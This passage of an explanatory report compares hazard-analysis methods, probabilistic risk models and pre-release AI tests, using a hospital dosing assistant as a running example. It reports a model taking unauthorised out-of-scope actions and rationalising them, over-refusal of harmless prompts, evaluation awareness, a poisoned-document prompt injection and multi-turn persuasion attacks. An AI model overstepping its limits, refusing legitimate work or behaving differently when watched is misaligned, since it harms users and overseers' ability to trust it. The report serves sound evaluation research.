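The methods differed more clearly in the causes they found. For most hazards, STPA gave several possible causes, such as a missing signal, a late signal or a faulty sensor, while FMEA tended to give one. But FMEA gave each hazard a priority number.

### Preferences and correct answers

Analysts can prefer a method without getting better results from it. In *A controlled experiment on component fault trees* (Jung, Jedlitschka and colleagues, 2013), 18 people from industry and academia modeled aviation systems with both ordinary fault trees and component fault trees, which analysts assemble from a small tree for each component. The participants rated component fault trees significantly higher for clarity, consistency and ease of maintenance, but the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions didn't differ significantly between the two methods.

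Unlike the Stuttgart researchers, Jung and colleagues counted wrong answers as well as right ones, so their result is more informative about quality. But with only 18 participants, they could easily have missed a modest difference. Clearer trees could also help in ways that a short exercise doesn't capture, such as when an engineer updates somebody else's analysis years later.

Sulaman and colleagues describe another experiment, by Stålhane and Sindre, that compared FMEA with misuse cases (short descriptions of how people might use a system wrongly). Misuse cases were better for failures in how users interact with a system, and FMEA was better for failures in its inner workings. On that evidence, the hospital would do better to choose a method for the part of the system it is worried about than to look for one that is best overall.

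### Seven teams at an ammonia store

European researchers have twice asked several professional teams to assess the same chemical plant. Eleven teams took part in the first exercise, from 1988 to 1990. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) write in *ASSURANCE* that the teams' final results differed very widely, but that the organizers couldn't examine the reasons in enough detail. A project record on CORDIS, the EU's research database, describes a plan for a Dutch ministry to run the same software package that one of the participants used. This would help separate differences between teams from differences between methods.

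The second exercise, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and was meant to find those reasons. Seven teams from companies, universities and public bodies assessed an ammonia store with one refrigerated 15,000-tonne tank and ten smaller pressurised tanks. They visited the site and used the same documents, but each team chose its own methods. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report the results in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*.

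The search for hazards went fairly well. Some teams worked down from an unwanted event, some worked up from individual faults, and others used checklists. Their scenarios differed a great deal in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events.

Six of the teams then estimated how often each event would happen, and their estimates differed greatly. For the rupture of a 10-inch pipe, they ranged from once in 2,500 years to once in 50 million years. Much of the difference came from the teams' assumptions rather than their methods. One team had assumed 10 metres of pipe and others 900, and only some had allowed for the hours when the pipe was out of use. The organizers therefore had the teams recalculate with the same pipe lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries.

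| Event | Highest estimate ÷ lowest, at first | With shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A pressurised storage tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| A truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

For seven of the eleven events, including some not shown here, the highest estimate was now less than 100 times the lowest. Estimates for the truck's unloading arm still differed widely because one team had split the event into four causes, including a truck that moves by accident and a badly connected flange. Published failure data covered only one of the four, a mechanical break. The team had to guess the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. The team may have been the most thorough on this point, and that made its estimate look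 like an outlier.

The result for the truck's tank is odder, because shared assumptions made the disagreement worse. One team raised its estimate more than 600-fold. That team and one other had used much the same approach. Both divided the plant into sections and looked up general failure rates, without adjusting them for this plant's safeguards. Of all the teams in the exercise, these two came closest to using the same method. After the recalculation, they gave the same figure for a 20-inch pipe, but their figures for the truck's tank differed by a factor of more than 300.

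The teams disagreed about consequences too. One team estimated that if one pressurised tank ruptured in calm, stable weather, ammonia could reach a concentration lethal to 1% of people as far as 570 metres away. Another team put the distance at 3,800 metres. A planner who relied on the first figure might allow houses where a planner who relied on the second would forbid them. The teams also defined "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed that the whole contents would escape at once, while others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid.

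The six teams agreed more about the order of the events than about their estimated frequencies. All of them ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely event, and four put the ship's unloading arm at the top. The seventh team didn't estimate frequencies. It counted how many independent things had to go wrong before an event could happen, and its ranking was nearly the opposite, with the truck's tank among the most likely events and the ship's arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that counting barriers leaves out how strong each barrier is. The hospital would make the same mistake if it counted a blocking program and a doctor as two barriers between a bad draft and a patient without asking how often the doctor misses a bad draft.

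If estimates for the hospital varied as much as the better ones did here, they could range from 0.5 to 50 injured patients a year. That range could hide the whole benefit of the blocking program, which was supposed to cut the figure from 5 to 0.5. An assessor could probably still trust a ranking of the hospital's hazards if everyone had the same description of the system.

### Whether FMEA and fault trees suit AI

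In the collision avoidance study, about five of the eight hazards that only FMEA found were software errors. This contradicts some researchers' claim that the older methods can't identify software errors at all, which goes further than Leveson's and Khlaaf's objections to FMEA's focus on components. The study does support the milder claim that FMEA misses hazards that STPA finds, but STPA also missed hazards that FMEA found. STPA had a small advantage with faulty interactions between components, which accounted for two of the 11 hazards that only STPA found and none of the eight that only FMEA found.

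The evidence against fault tree analysis (FTA) comes mainly from three lists that students wrote. FTA came last in the Stuttgart experiment, which counted software requirements. That is a harsh test of FTA, because a fault tree explains how one chosen event could happen. A fairer test would check whether the trees contained the right causes.

None of these systems resembled a language model. An engineer can state what a train door is supposed to do and list the few ways it can go wrong. The closest thing to AI was the collision avoidance system's object detector, which in a modern car may well be a trained model. Both analysts treated it as a component that sends a correct signal, a wrong one, a late one or none. A trained detector might miss only pedestrians in dark coats at dusk, and listing "wrong signal" as a possible failure doesn't help anyone find that gap. Switching from FMEA to STPA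 wouldn't solve this problem, because finding out where the model fails still requires testing.

Rismani and colleagues used both methods on image generators and happened to get 47 entries from each. The equal totals are little help in judging which list was more useful, because a failure mode and an unsafe action are different kinds of entry, but they show that either method can produce a substantial list for an AI system. The evidence therefore doesn't justify ruling out FMEA for AI, though it gives developers good reason not to rely on FMEA alone.

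None of these experiments included a group working without a formal method, and none of the researchers tracked the systems in use to see whether a longer list of hazards led to fewer accidents. A longer list doesn't make anyone safer if the extra entries are trivial or nobody acts on them.

Scoring by the length of the list would be especially misleading in a comparison between human analysts and language models. A model can list 300 hazards for the hospital's assistant in a few minutes, and under the Stuttgart formula it would score far higher than a pharmacist who listed 12, even if only the pharmacist had noticed the missing kidney column. A fair test needs a penalty for false alarms and a list of the system's real hazards to check answers against. Known accidents are a poor source for that list because a language model may have read the accident reports during training. Experimenters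 could avoid this problem by designing a new system and hiding the hazards in it themselves.

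## Estimating probabilities with risk models and expert judgement

The hospital's managers can't work out from a list of hazards how many overdoses to expect. If nobody has used the system yet, assessors have to estimate that number from partial data and expert judgement. Engineers call the numerical version of this work probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces PRA to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's analysts used fault trees and event trees to break a nuclear accident into smaller events, estimate a probability for each and combine the probabilities. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of coolant, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works.

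### Multiplying uncertain steps

Assessors choose a harm and write the path to it as a series of steps. They estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply:

P(harm) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The hospital's figure of 5 injured patients a year came from a chain like this, with a single number for each link. Before anyone has used the assistant, most of those numbers would be guesses, so an honest assessor would give each one a range. In this invented version, the hospital knows from its records how many orders are for patients with poor kidney function and has to estimate the other numbers.

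| Step | Estimate (low, best, high) | Yearly total (low, best, high) | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order is for a patient with poor kidneys | 1 in 20 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Assistant drafts too strong a dose | 1 in 50, 1 in 25, 2 in 25 | 50, 100, 200 | 4 |
| Doctor misses it | 1 in 30, 1 in 10, 3 in 10 | 1.7, 10, 60 | 36 |
| Patient is injured | 1 in 3, 1 in 2, 3 in 4 | 0.6, 5, 45 | 81 |

The best estimate is still 5, but the highest total is now 81 times the lowest. Multiplying the estimates also multiplies the ratios between their high and low values (4 × 9 × 2.25 = 81), so the total is much more uncertain than any single estimate.

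The extremes are unlikely, because every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction. Assessors therefore often run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each step, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the errors are independent, and the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Nine in ten results then fall between about 1.3 and 19.5 injured patients a year. Assessors can also use the simulation to find which evidence would narrow this interval most. If a trial established that doctors miss exactly 1 bad draft in 10, for example, the interval would shrink to between about 2.2 and 11.

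Independence is a strong assumption here. If the hospital's patients are sicker than the assessors thought, their records will be more complicated, so the assistant will probably make more mistakes and the doctors will probably miss more of them. Each overdose will probably also do more damage. All three errors then push the total towards 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence, though it is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping malware avoid detection. Estimating the correlations is laborious because n uncertain quantities form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 quantities have 10 correlations and 10 quantities have 45.

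### An adaptation for general-purpose AI

The hospital's assistant has one job, so its chain is short. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose a version of PRA for systems that can do many things, with a spreadsheet workbook for carrying it out, in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They chose breadth over depth because they considered a rough answer about the most serious risks more valuable than a precise answer about a minor one.

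Assessors search for hazards using a taxonomy with four main categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, what its tools and surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. Each category divides into groups, then into narrower "aspects", and then into individual hazards. The hazards in the workbook are only examples, and assessors have to add those that fit their own system.

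For each aspect, assessors carry out a "bottleneck analysis", in which they hold everything else fixed and ask what harm would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level. In the hospital, the aspect might be the assistant's authority over orders. If managers let it approve its own drafts, its 100 excessive doses a year would injure 50 patients instead of 5, without any change in its abilities. Assessors also separate harm from incompetence from harm from competence, where a system succeeds at something nobody should want. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms and think ordinary accuracy tests are poor at finding them.

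Assessors then model the pathway from the system to the harm. For example, suppose an AI system can add outside documents to its reference library. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the system adds it to the library. The system later retrieves the document to answer a question, follows the instructions, and sends private data to a stranger. Assessors can trace this path forwards from the system's ability to add documents or backwards from the leak. Doing both may reveal steps that one direction would miss.

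They rate the outcome in bands, because precise figures would be spurious for events without a track record. The severity bands for deaths and damage are:

| Level | Deaths | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million or more |
| 2, tragic | 20 or more | $200 million or more |
| 3, severe | 700 or more | $7 billion or more |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 or more | $40 billion or more |
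| 5, extreme | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion or more |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | $400 trillion or more |

The boundaries for deaths are a convention. To reflect how harm can cascade to larger scales, Wisakanto and colleagues multiplied successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on) and rounded the results. Some entries in the full table look like mistakes. For example, level 4 requires 12 million long-term unemployed people, but level 5 requires only 15,000.

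The scale has nine likelihood levels. The top eight each cover a factor of ten, from above 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100 million, and the lowest covers anything rarer than 1 in a trillion. As printed, the scale has no level for probabilities between those two figures, such as 1 in a billion.

A second table converts each pair of ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9. If team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that someone can justify. The final report card also gives the highest level found in each group of aspects, so that milder scenarios don't dilute the worst one. However, a system whose worst scenarios are level 5 gets the same top rating whether it has one of them or a hundred. Addressing Yu and colleagues' concern that tolerable risks can add up to an intolerable total would require a separate calculation.

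Wisakanto and colleagues claim that their framework covers more hazards than the usual selective tests, makes assumptions traceable and lets people compare risk levels across systems. They concede that the results may not be perfectly reproducible and cannot guarantee safety. Their evidence is favourable comments from expert reviewers, and the framework's workbook was still in its first user tests. Nobody has yet shown that two teams using it would give the same system similar ratings.

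### A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, went further and put figures on nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable attackers. For each, they calculated:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

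The researchers split the chance that an attack succeeds into the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the previous step succeeding. They used threat reports and past cases to estimate a baseline for attacks with little or no AI. Experts then judged how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could complete hacking tasks of a given difficulty from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

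The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, because even that required 50 estimates from each person, with ranges and reasons. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human specialist checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

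In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline, most of all for amateur phishing. A model able to complete all the benchmark tasks raised it further. The researchers also calculated each factor's contribution, using logarithms because the factors multiply. For example, if AI doubled the number of attackers and raised their chance of success by half, damage would triple. On a logarithmic scale, the extra attackers would account for ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or 63%, of the increase. No factor was consistently the largest across the nine scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest.

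Expected damage fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers, but part of the fall came from the arithmetic. For quantities such as damage, the researchers used a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

In an invented case, damage per attack is most likely $10 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million, which gives a mean of $23.5 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely figure to $11 million but narrows the range to between $5 million and $20 million, the mean drops to $11.5 million. The calculated risk falls by about half, even though the expert thinks a typical attack would do slightly more damage. Murray and colleagues noticed that their simulated experts often narrowed skewed ranges in this way.

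The simulated experts also differed from the human experts on the one scenario both assessed. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk based on the human estimates could be more than ten times as large as the increase based on the simulated ones. The results for the other eight scenarios depend on simulated experts alone, so the "seven of nine" finding reflects one language model's judgement as much as it reflects cybercrime. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

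### How experts estimate, and how often they are right

The nine specialists followed a standard structured elicitation procedure meant to reduce common biases. Each gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a meeting led by experienced forecasters, and each gave a second set of estimates in private. The researchers kept each person's answers together in the simulation, so a pessimist's high estimates were used together.

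Specialists can still make careless mistakes under this procedure. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it. The researchers also checked whether each person gave wider ranges when their guesses were further from the group's average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across individuals, with a mean of 0.38. Murray and colleagues point out that this measures agreement, and that the whole group could be wrong.

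Other industries also rely on expert judgement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses it to assess the risks of power plants. Nuclear engineers, however, work with designs that change slowly. Jackson and colleagues report that few people understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Generalists with a good forecasting record may partly substitute for them, but participants at the workshop behind the paper doubted that forecasting skill would carry over to highly technical questions.

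Forecasts of AI progress can at least be checked against what happens, and panels have often underestimated that progress. In 2025, AI models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists and generalists surveyed three years earlier had both thought this very unlikely. An error like this makes a risk model out of date sooner than its builders expect. It doesn't necessarily make the model's estimates wrong, because Murray and colleagues asked what would follow if an AI could do a certain task, not when it would be able to.

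A good record on benchmarks wouldn't show that somebody can estimate rare harms either. Suppose one expert puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10,000. The first estimate implies a 99.0% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second implies a 99.9% chance, so ten quiet years would barely help us judge who was right. Jackson and colleagues see no way around this for catastrophes that have never happened, and suggest checking parts of a risk model instead. The hospital could do the same by measuring how many bad drafts its doctors miss, even if deaths were too rare to count.

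Simulated experts are much cheaper, but asking a language model how dangerous language models are risks circularity, because the model may share the blind spots of the system being assessed. Jackson and colleagues want humans to oversee such estimates. They also want evidence of accuracy beyond agreement with human experts whose own estimates nobody has verified.

### How a grid can reverse the order

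Many assessors still convert their estimates into cells on a grid. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice lets developers use a risk score, a grid or a full probability distribution. The choice matters because, as Cox (2008) showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, a grid can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

The example below uses the likelihood bands and decision rules from the earlier grids, and assumes that "critical" means 10 to 100 extra days in hospital.

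| Hazard | Probability per order | Extra days | Cell | Decision | Expected days per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 90 | 11 | 2B | Stop operations | 0.12 |
| B | 1 in 110 | 90 | 2C | Senior managers decide | 0.82 |

Hazard B is nearly seven times as large as hazard A, but only hazard A stops operations. In practice, nobody could tell the two probabilities apart, but an assessor might well know that one injury lasts eight times as long as the other. The grid loses this information because it puts both injuries in the same category, "critical".

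Cox also found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. The hazards people compare in practice aren't paired at random, and any grid can separate a common fatal error from a rare minor one. Cox wanted people to use grids cautiously and explain the judgements built into them. As the risk consultant Julian Talbot points out, Cox did not call for abolishing them.

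Rankings can also depend on an arbitrary choice of scoring direction, according to a review of 30 papers that recommended grids, summarized by the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Suppose hazards are scored from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst, and one hazard gets 5 for severity and 1 for likelihood while another gets 2 and 3. Multiplying the scores gives 5 and 6, so the second hazard ranks as worse. If 1 is the worst score instead, the same judgements become 1 and 5 for the first hazard and 4 and 3 for the second. The products are then 5 and 12, and the first hazard ranks as worse because a lower product now means greater risk.

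Wisakanto and colleagues' framework also ends in a grid of severity and likelihood bands. The third severity band runs from 700 to 40,000 deaths, and most likelihood bands span a factor of ten, so two scenarios in the same cell can differ more than 500-fold in expected deaths. Their workbook preserves the reasoning behind each rating, which a reader would need to tell such scenarios apart.

### Setting the limit

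An estimate leads to a decision only when somebody compares it with a limit. Some aviation requirements, for example, limit the probability of a catastrophic failure to less than 1 in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can use such a limit to work out how reliable each part of a system must be. Suppose the hospital's managers would tolerate one injured patient every ten years, which at 50,000 orders a year is 1 in 500,000 orders. Before the doctor's check, 1 order in 1,000 would injure a patient, so the doctors could miss no more than 1 in 500 of these bad drafts. Hardly anyone would expect tired doctors to be that reliable, so the managers would have to change the assistant instead.

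They must also decide which figure to compare with the limit. In the simulation above, half the results are below 5 injuries a year, but the average is about 7 because the high results lie farther from the middle than the low ones. A less cautious hospital with a limit of 6 could approve the assistant if it used the middle figure, but would reject it if it used the average or the top of the 90% interval, 19.5. Jackson and colleagues favour cautious upper estimates for enforcing limits. They warn that most AI risk models cover only some of the ways harm could happen, so the models' totals are closer to a minimum.

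For advanced AI, neither the legal definitions of severe harm nor the companies' capability thresholds set a maximum probability of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework, built around what OpenAI calls "tracked categories", at 9% for its risk modelling method. The score was low partly because the framework didn't explicitly estimate the probability and size of each harm.

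Some of the researchers behind the workshop paper have proposed a model that would estimate the probability of a cyber threat crossing a set limit, and so trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. Someone would still have to choose the limit, and in Starr's view that choice belongs to the public and its institutions. Governments can also refuse to set a probability, as in the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which ban the weapons outright instead of reducing the risk to an agreed level.

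### Whether rough numbers are better than none

Murray and colleagues argue for numerical estimates mainly because people can dispute them precisely. Two assessors who both call a risk "moderate" may not notice that they disagree, but if one thinks doctors miss 1 bad draft in 30 and the other thinks 3 in 10, they know what to measure. Managers can also use numerical estimates to compare safeguards, which is difficult with a capability test alone because it doesn't show how much a safeguard reduces the harm.

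On the other hand, readers may overlook the guesswork behind a numerical estimate. Workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that a detailed model built on poor data can give a false sense of accuracy, and that changing a weak assumption can greatly change its results. Adding detail can make this worse, because every new step needs another estimate. Partly for this reason, some researchers only map the pathways to harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes this approach and notes that "risk modeling" has no universally accepted definition.

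Defenders of numerical estimates reply that leaving them out doesn't remove the guesswork. A manager who approves the assistant because the risk seems low has also made an estimate, but nobody can check it. They also propose ways to limit false precision, such as wide bands and published ranges. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. Even if the models give different estimates of the total damage, the same safeguard may reduce it most in all of them, which can be enough to choose that safeguard. This result is less reassuring if all the models rely on the same few experts or the same benchmark.

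The hardest objection to answer is that risk models leave out harms nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that probabilities lose much of their meaning when analysts can't list the possible outcomes, and proposes alternating between inventing plausible catastrophes and estimating their likelihood and cost. This can lengthen the list, but nobody can know when it is complete, and wide ranges on the listed harms don't account for a missing one. If the hospital's assessors had never noticed that the dosing table leaves out kidney function, their model would have omitted the resulting overdoses, however carefully they simulated the rest.

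## Tests of models before release

Testers can measure how often the hospital's assistant drafts too strong a dose by giving it a few thousand patient records and counting the errors. Developers of large AI models run tests like this before a release, and they base many of their public statements about safety on the scores.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that people should read pre-release tests as scientific experiments, asking what the testers measured and which claims the measurement supports. The tests fall into three groups. Capability tests show what a model can do, such as whether it could help a poisoner choose a drug. Propensity tests show what it tends to do, such as how often its draft contains an overdose when a doctor makes an ordinary request. Safeguard tests show how well refusals and filters work against someone who wants a harmful result.

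Usage of the term "safety eval" varies. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, a set of recommendations published on November 13, 2026, uses it for a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including the model's replies to harmful requests. It does not count tests of specific capabilities as safety evals.

### What a model could do

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released in September, includes a test of how effectively a model plans and runs a simulated covert influence operation. A model that refused would score badly whatever its abilities, so Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training. This variant scored higher than Claude Opus 5 and slightly lower than Claude Mythos 5.1.

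That result indicates a risk only if several other things are also true. Someone has to want to run such a campaign and choose this model for it. The released model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring have to fail. Real people have to react roughly as the simulation assumes, and the campaign has to do more damage than one the same person could have run without the model. Murray and colleagues had to ask experts about similar conditions for cyberattacks because benchmark scores don't measure them.

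A reassuring test result also depends on assumptions. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as capable of helping to make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones, partly because it shares several weaknesses with Mythos 5.1 that limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. That conclusion assumes that attackers lack the expertise themselves, that testers have seen the model's best work, and that the model isn't concealing what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August about earlier models, makes the last assumption explicit by claiming that strong covert capabilities are unlikely, and lists the possibility that this claim is wrong among its limitations. This at least lets critics see which claim to challenge. Trials with human participants are a better way to study whether a person could work around the model's weaknesses.

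### What a model tends to do

Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks before OpenAI released it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unrequested harmful action against a target outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did this, though the institute ran fewer tests on it. Astra sometimes went ahead even after the testers had told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. In some runs, it wrote in its reasoning that an action was outside the permitted scope, then gave a reason to proceed, such as that the action was harmless.

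The institute ran these tests in a simulation, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. It cautioned that the model may have acted differently because it suspected the situation was simulated, but still counted the actions as failures to follow instructions.

Suppose that 1 real task in 10,000 offers a similar opportunity and that safeguards stop nine attempts in ten. Both numbers are invented. The expected rates would then be:

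Astra: 0.292 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 ≈ 2.9 per million tasks

Sol: 0.063 × 1/10,000 × 1/10 ≈ 0.6 per million tasks

The 29.2% is therefore a very poor forecast of what users will see. The ratio between the models, about 4.6, would apply in real use only if both had the same opportunities and the safeguards worked equally well on both. A more capable model may be given harder tasks and more freedom, which could make the ratio larger. The calculation also covers only the actions themselves, so someone would still have to estimate how many of them hurt anyone.

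Some testers try to narrow the gap by simulating a particular workplace. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations of how a model might behave inside an AI company that uses it for safety research. This is closer to Khlaaf's demand for a stated domain, since the result concerns one use by one kind of organization.

### How well safeguards hold

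Scale AI's *Fortress* is a benchmark of more than 1,000 prompts that human experts wrote to try to get a model to help with weapons, political violence or crime. Each prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the reply contains usable help. Three AI models answer the questions, and the majority decides. A reply's harm score is the percentage of questions that get a "yes", and a model's risk score is the average over all prompts. Each harmful prompt also has a harmless partner on a similar subject, used to measure how often the model refuses when it shouldn't.

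| Model | Risk score (0–100, lower is better) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

These models are old now, but they show the range. Of two models from 2026, Meta's Muse Spark got a risk score of 20.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning off got 20.5. Each score has a margin of almost three points, so the test can't distinguish between them.

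A risk score of 20 out of 100 can mean different things. One model might answer a fifth of the prompts in full and refuse the rest, while another might give a fifth of the answer to every prompt. The first is probably more dangerous, because a criminal who gets one complete plan doesn't need the others. To estimate the risk from either score, an assessor also has to know whether the answers would work, whether the criminal could have found them elsewhere, and what happens when he tries again after a refusal.

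A test of a model may not cover the filters that a company adds around it. In coding and computer tasks, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models that Anthropic compared, but Anthropic ran those tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. The low refusal rate therefore describes the model alone, rather than the system with safeguards that customers use.

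Outside testers of Claude Fable 5 had the opposite difficulty. When the company's safeguards flagged a request, testers could count a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how each tester chose between a "pure" test of the model and a "practical" test that included refusals and substitutions. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis recorded substitutions on roughly 8% of its tasks. Either choice is defensible if the tester states it. The practical test is the relevant one for the hospital, because its patients are exposed to the whole product.

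### Refusal rates and single prompts

A test has construct validity if it measures the thing it is named after. Refusal rates show how a test can lack it. appliedscientific's *RefusalBench* gives models biology prompts that range from harmless to clearly dangerous. Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, so they look similar by that measure. But Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the harmless prompts, while Kimi K2.6 refused 91%.

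The benchmark's main score, Youden's J, takes both into account:

J = share of dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model that refuses everything gets a J of 1 − 1 = 0. Kimi's J is at most about 0.09, while Grok's is at least 0.92. Kimi's high refusal rate mostly shows that it refuses biology questions in general.

Anthropic's November paper makes the same objection with higher-stakes examples. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a refusal test but leave a person in crisis without support or a referral to human help. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the paper's view that "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". In another of Anthropic's examples, a user who means no harm asks about the appropriate dose of a drug, and a wrong answer could do a lot of harm. If the hospital's assistant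 refused to draft anything for kidney patients, it would never cause an overdose, but some patients would go without treatment. Anthropic therefore wants testers to measure harmful compliance and needless refusal together, as Fortress and RefusalBench do.

Tests that consist of one prompt and one reply can also miss harmful requests that are spread over several questions. Business Standard describes an example from Anthropic's paper, in which a user presents a romance scam as an effort to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks innocent on its own. Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user and adapt to the replies, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

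Long conversations would produce more failures even if nobody escalated. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in ten is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Persuasion raises the risk further. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, built an automated attacker called STING that splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests and adjusts them as it goes. They tried it on 176 harmful tasks, and Petersen reports in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* that some models completed about twice as many as they did in single-prompt tests. The researchers also measured how quickly each attack succeeded, which makes the comparison fairer to methods that get fewer attempts.

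In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested leading commercial models with single prompts and in long conversations, and the two methods ranked the models differently. Single-prompt results therefore don't reliably show which models are safer in long conversations. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products and so has an interest in the finding, but Anthropic's results for its own model point the same way. Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single prompts, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Judging whether Opus 5.5 is safer overall requires deciding how much each of those harms matters.

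Whole conversations take a long time to read, so testers increasingly have AI models grade them. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has warned that such graders may miss harmful information, prefer longer answers, and favour models from their own developer. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) checked its grader more thoroughly than most. Two different AI graders agreed closely (a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect), and the main grader agreed fairly well with a psychiatrist who scored whole conversations (0.73 on a stricter measure of agreement). For single replies, the correlation was 0.49 between a human and the AI, and 0.41 between two humans. The grader was about as reliable as another person, but people didn't agree much about what a safe reply was, and more computing power won't fix that disagreement.

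### Scores that rise with general ability

Ren and co-authors warned in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability. If so, a developer can raise a "safety" score just by training a stronger model. Two years later, Conley and Chang made the same criticism of single-prompt attack tests, citing meta-analyses that link the scores to growing capability rather than to progress on safety.

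A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate with ability. Suppose a test asks the hospital's assistant for the maximum dose of 200 drugs. A stronger model would probably get more of them right, and patients would be safer for it. The mistake is to treat the score as evidence about harms that grow with ability, such as taking actions that nobody authorized. If a safety test merely ranks models by ability, the assessor learns nothing from it that ordinary benchmarks didn't already show. Using such a test to measure safety again confuses reliability with safety.

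Recent propensity tests seem to measure something other than general ability. Astra is a more capable model than GPT-5.6 Sol but did far worse in the AI Security Institute's simulation. This suggests that evaluators need to check a score against general ability before calling it a safety score, and that some scores will pass.

Small design choices can also change a test's result. Anthropic's paper mentions two such choices: whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and the order of the answer options. If reordering the options changes the score, the score partly reflects their order.

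### When a model recognises the test

Testers have worried that AI models would behave better than usual when they know they are being tested, as a person might when an inspector is watching. A model's recognition that it may be in a test is called evaluation awareness. Testers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions it in its written reasoning, which misses any awareness that the model doesn't write down.

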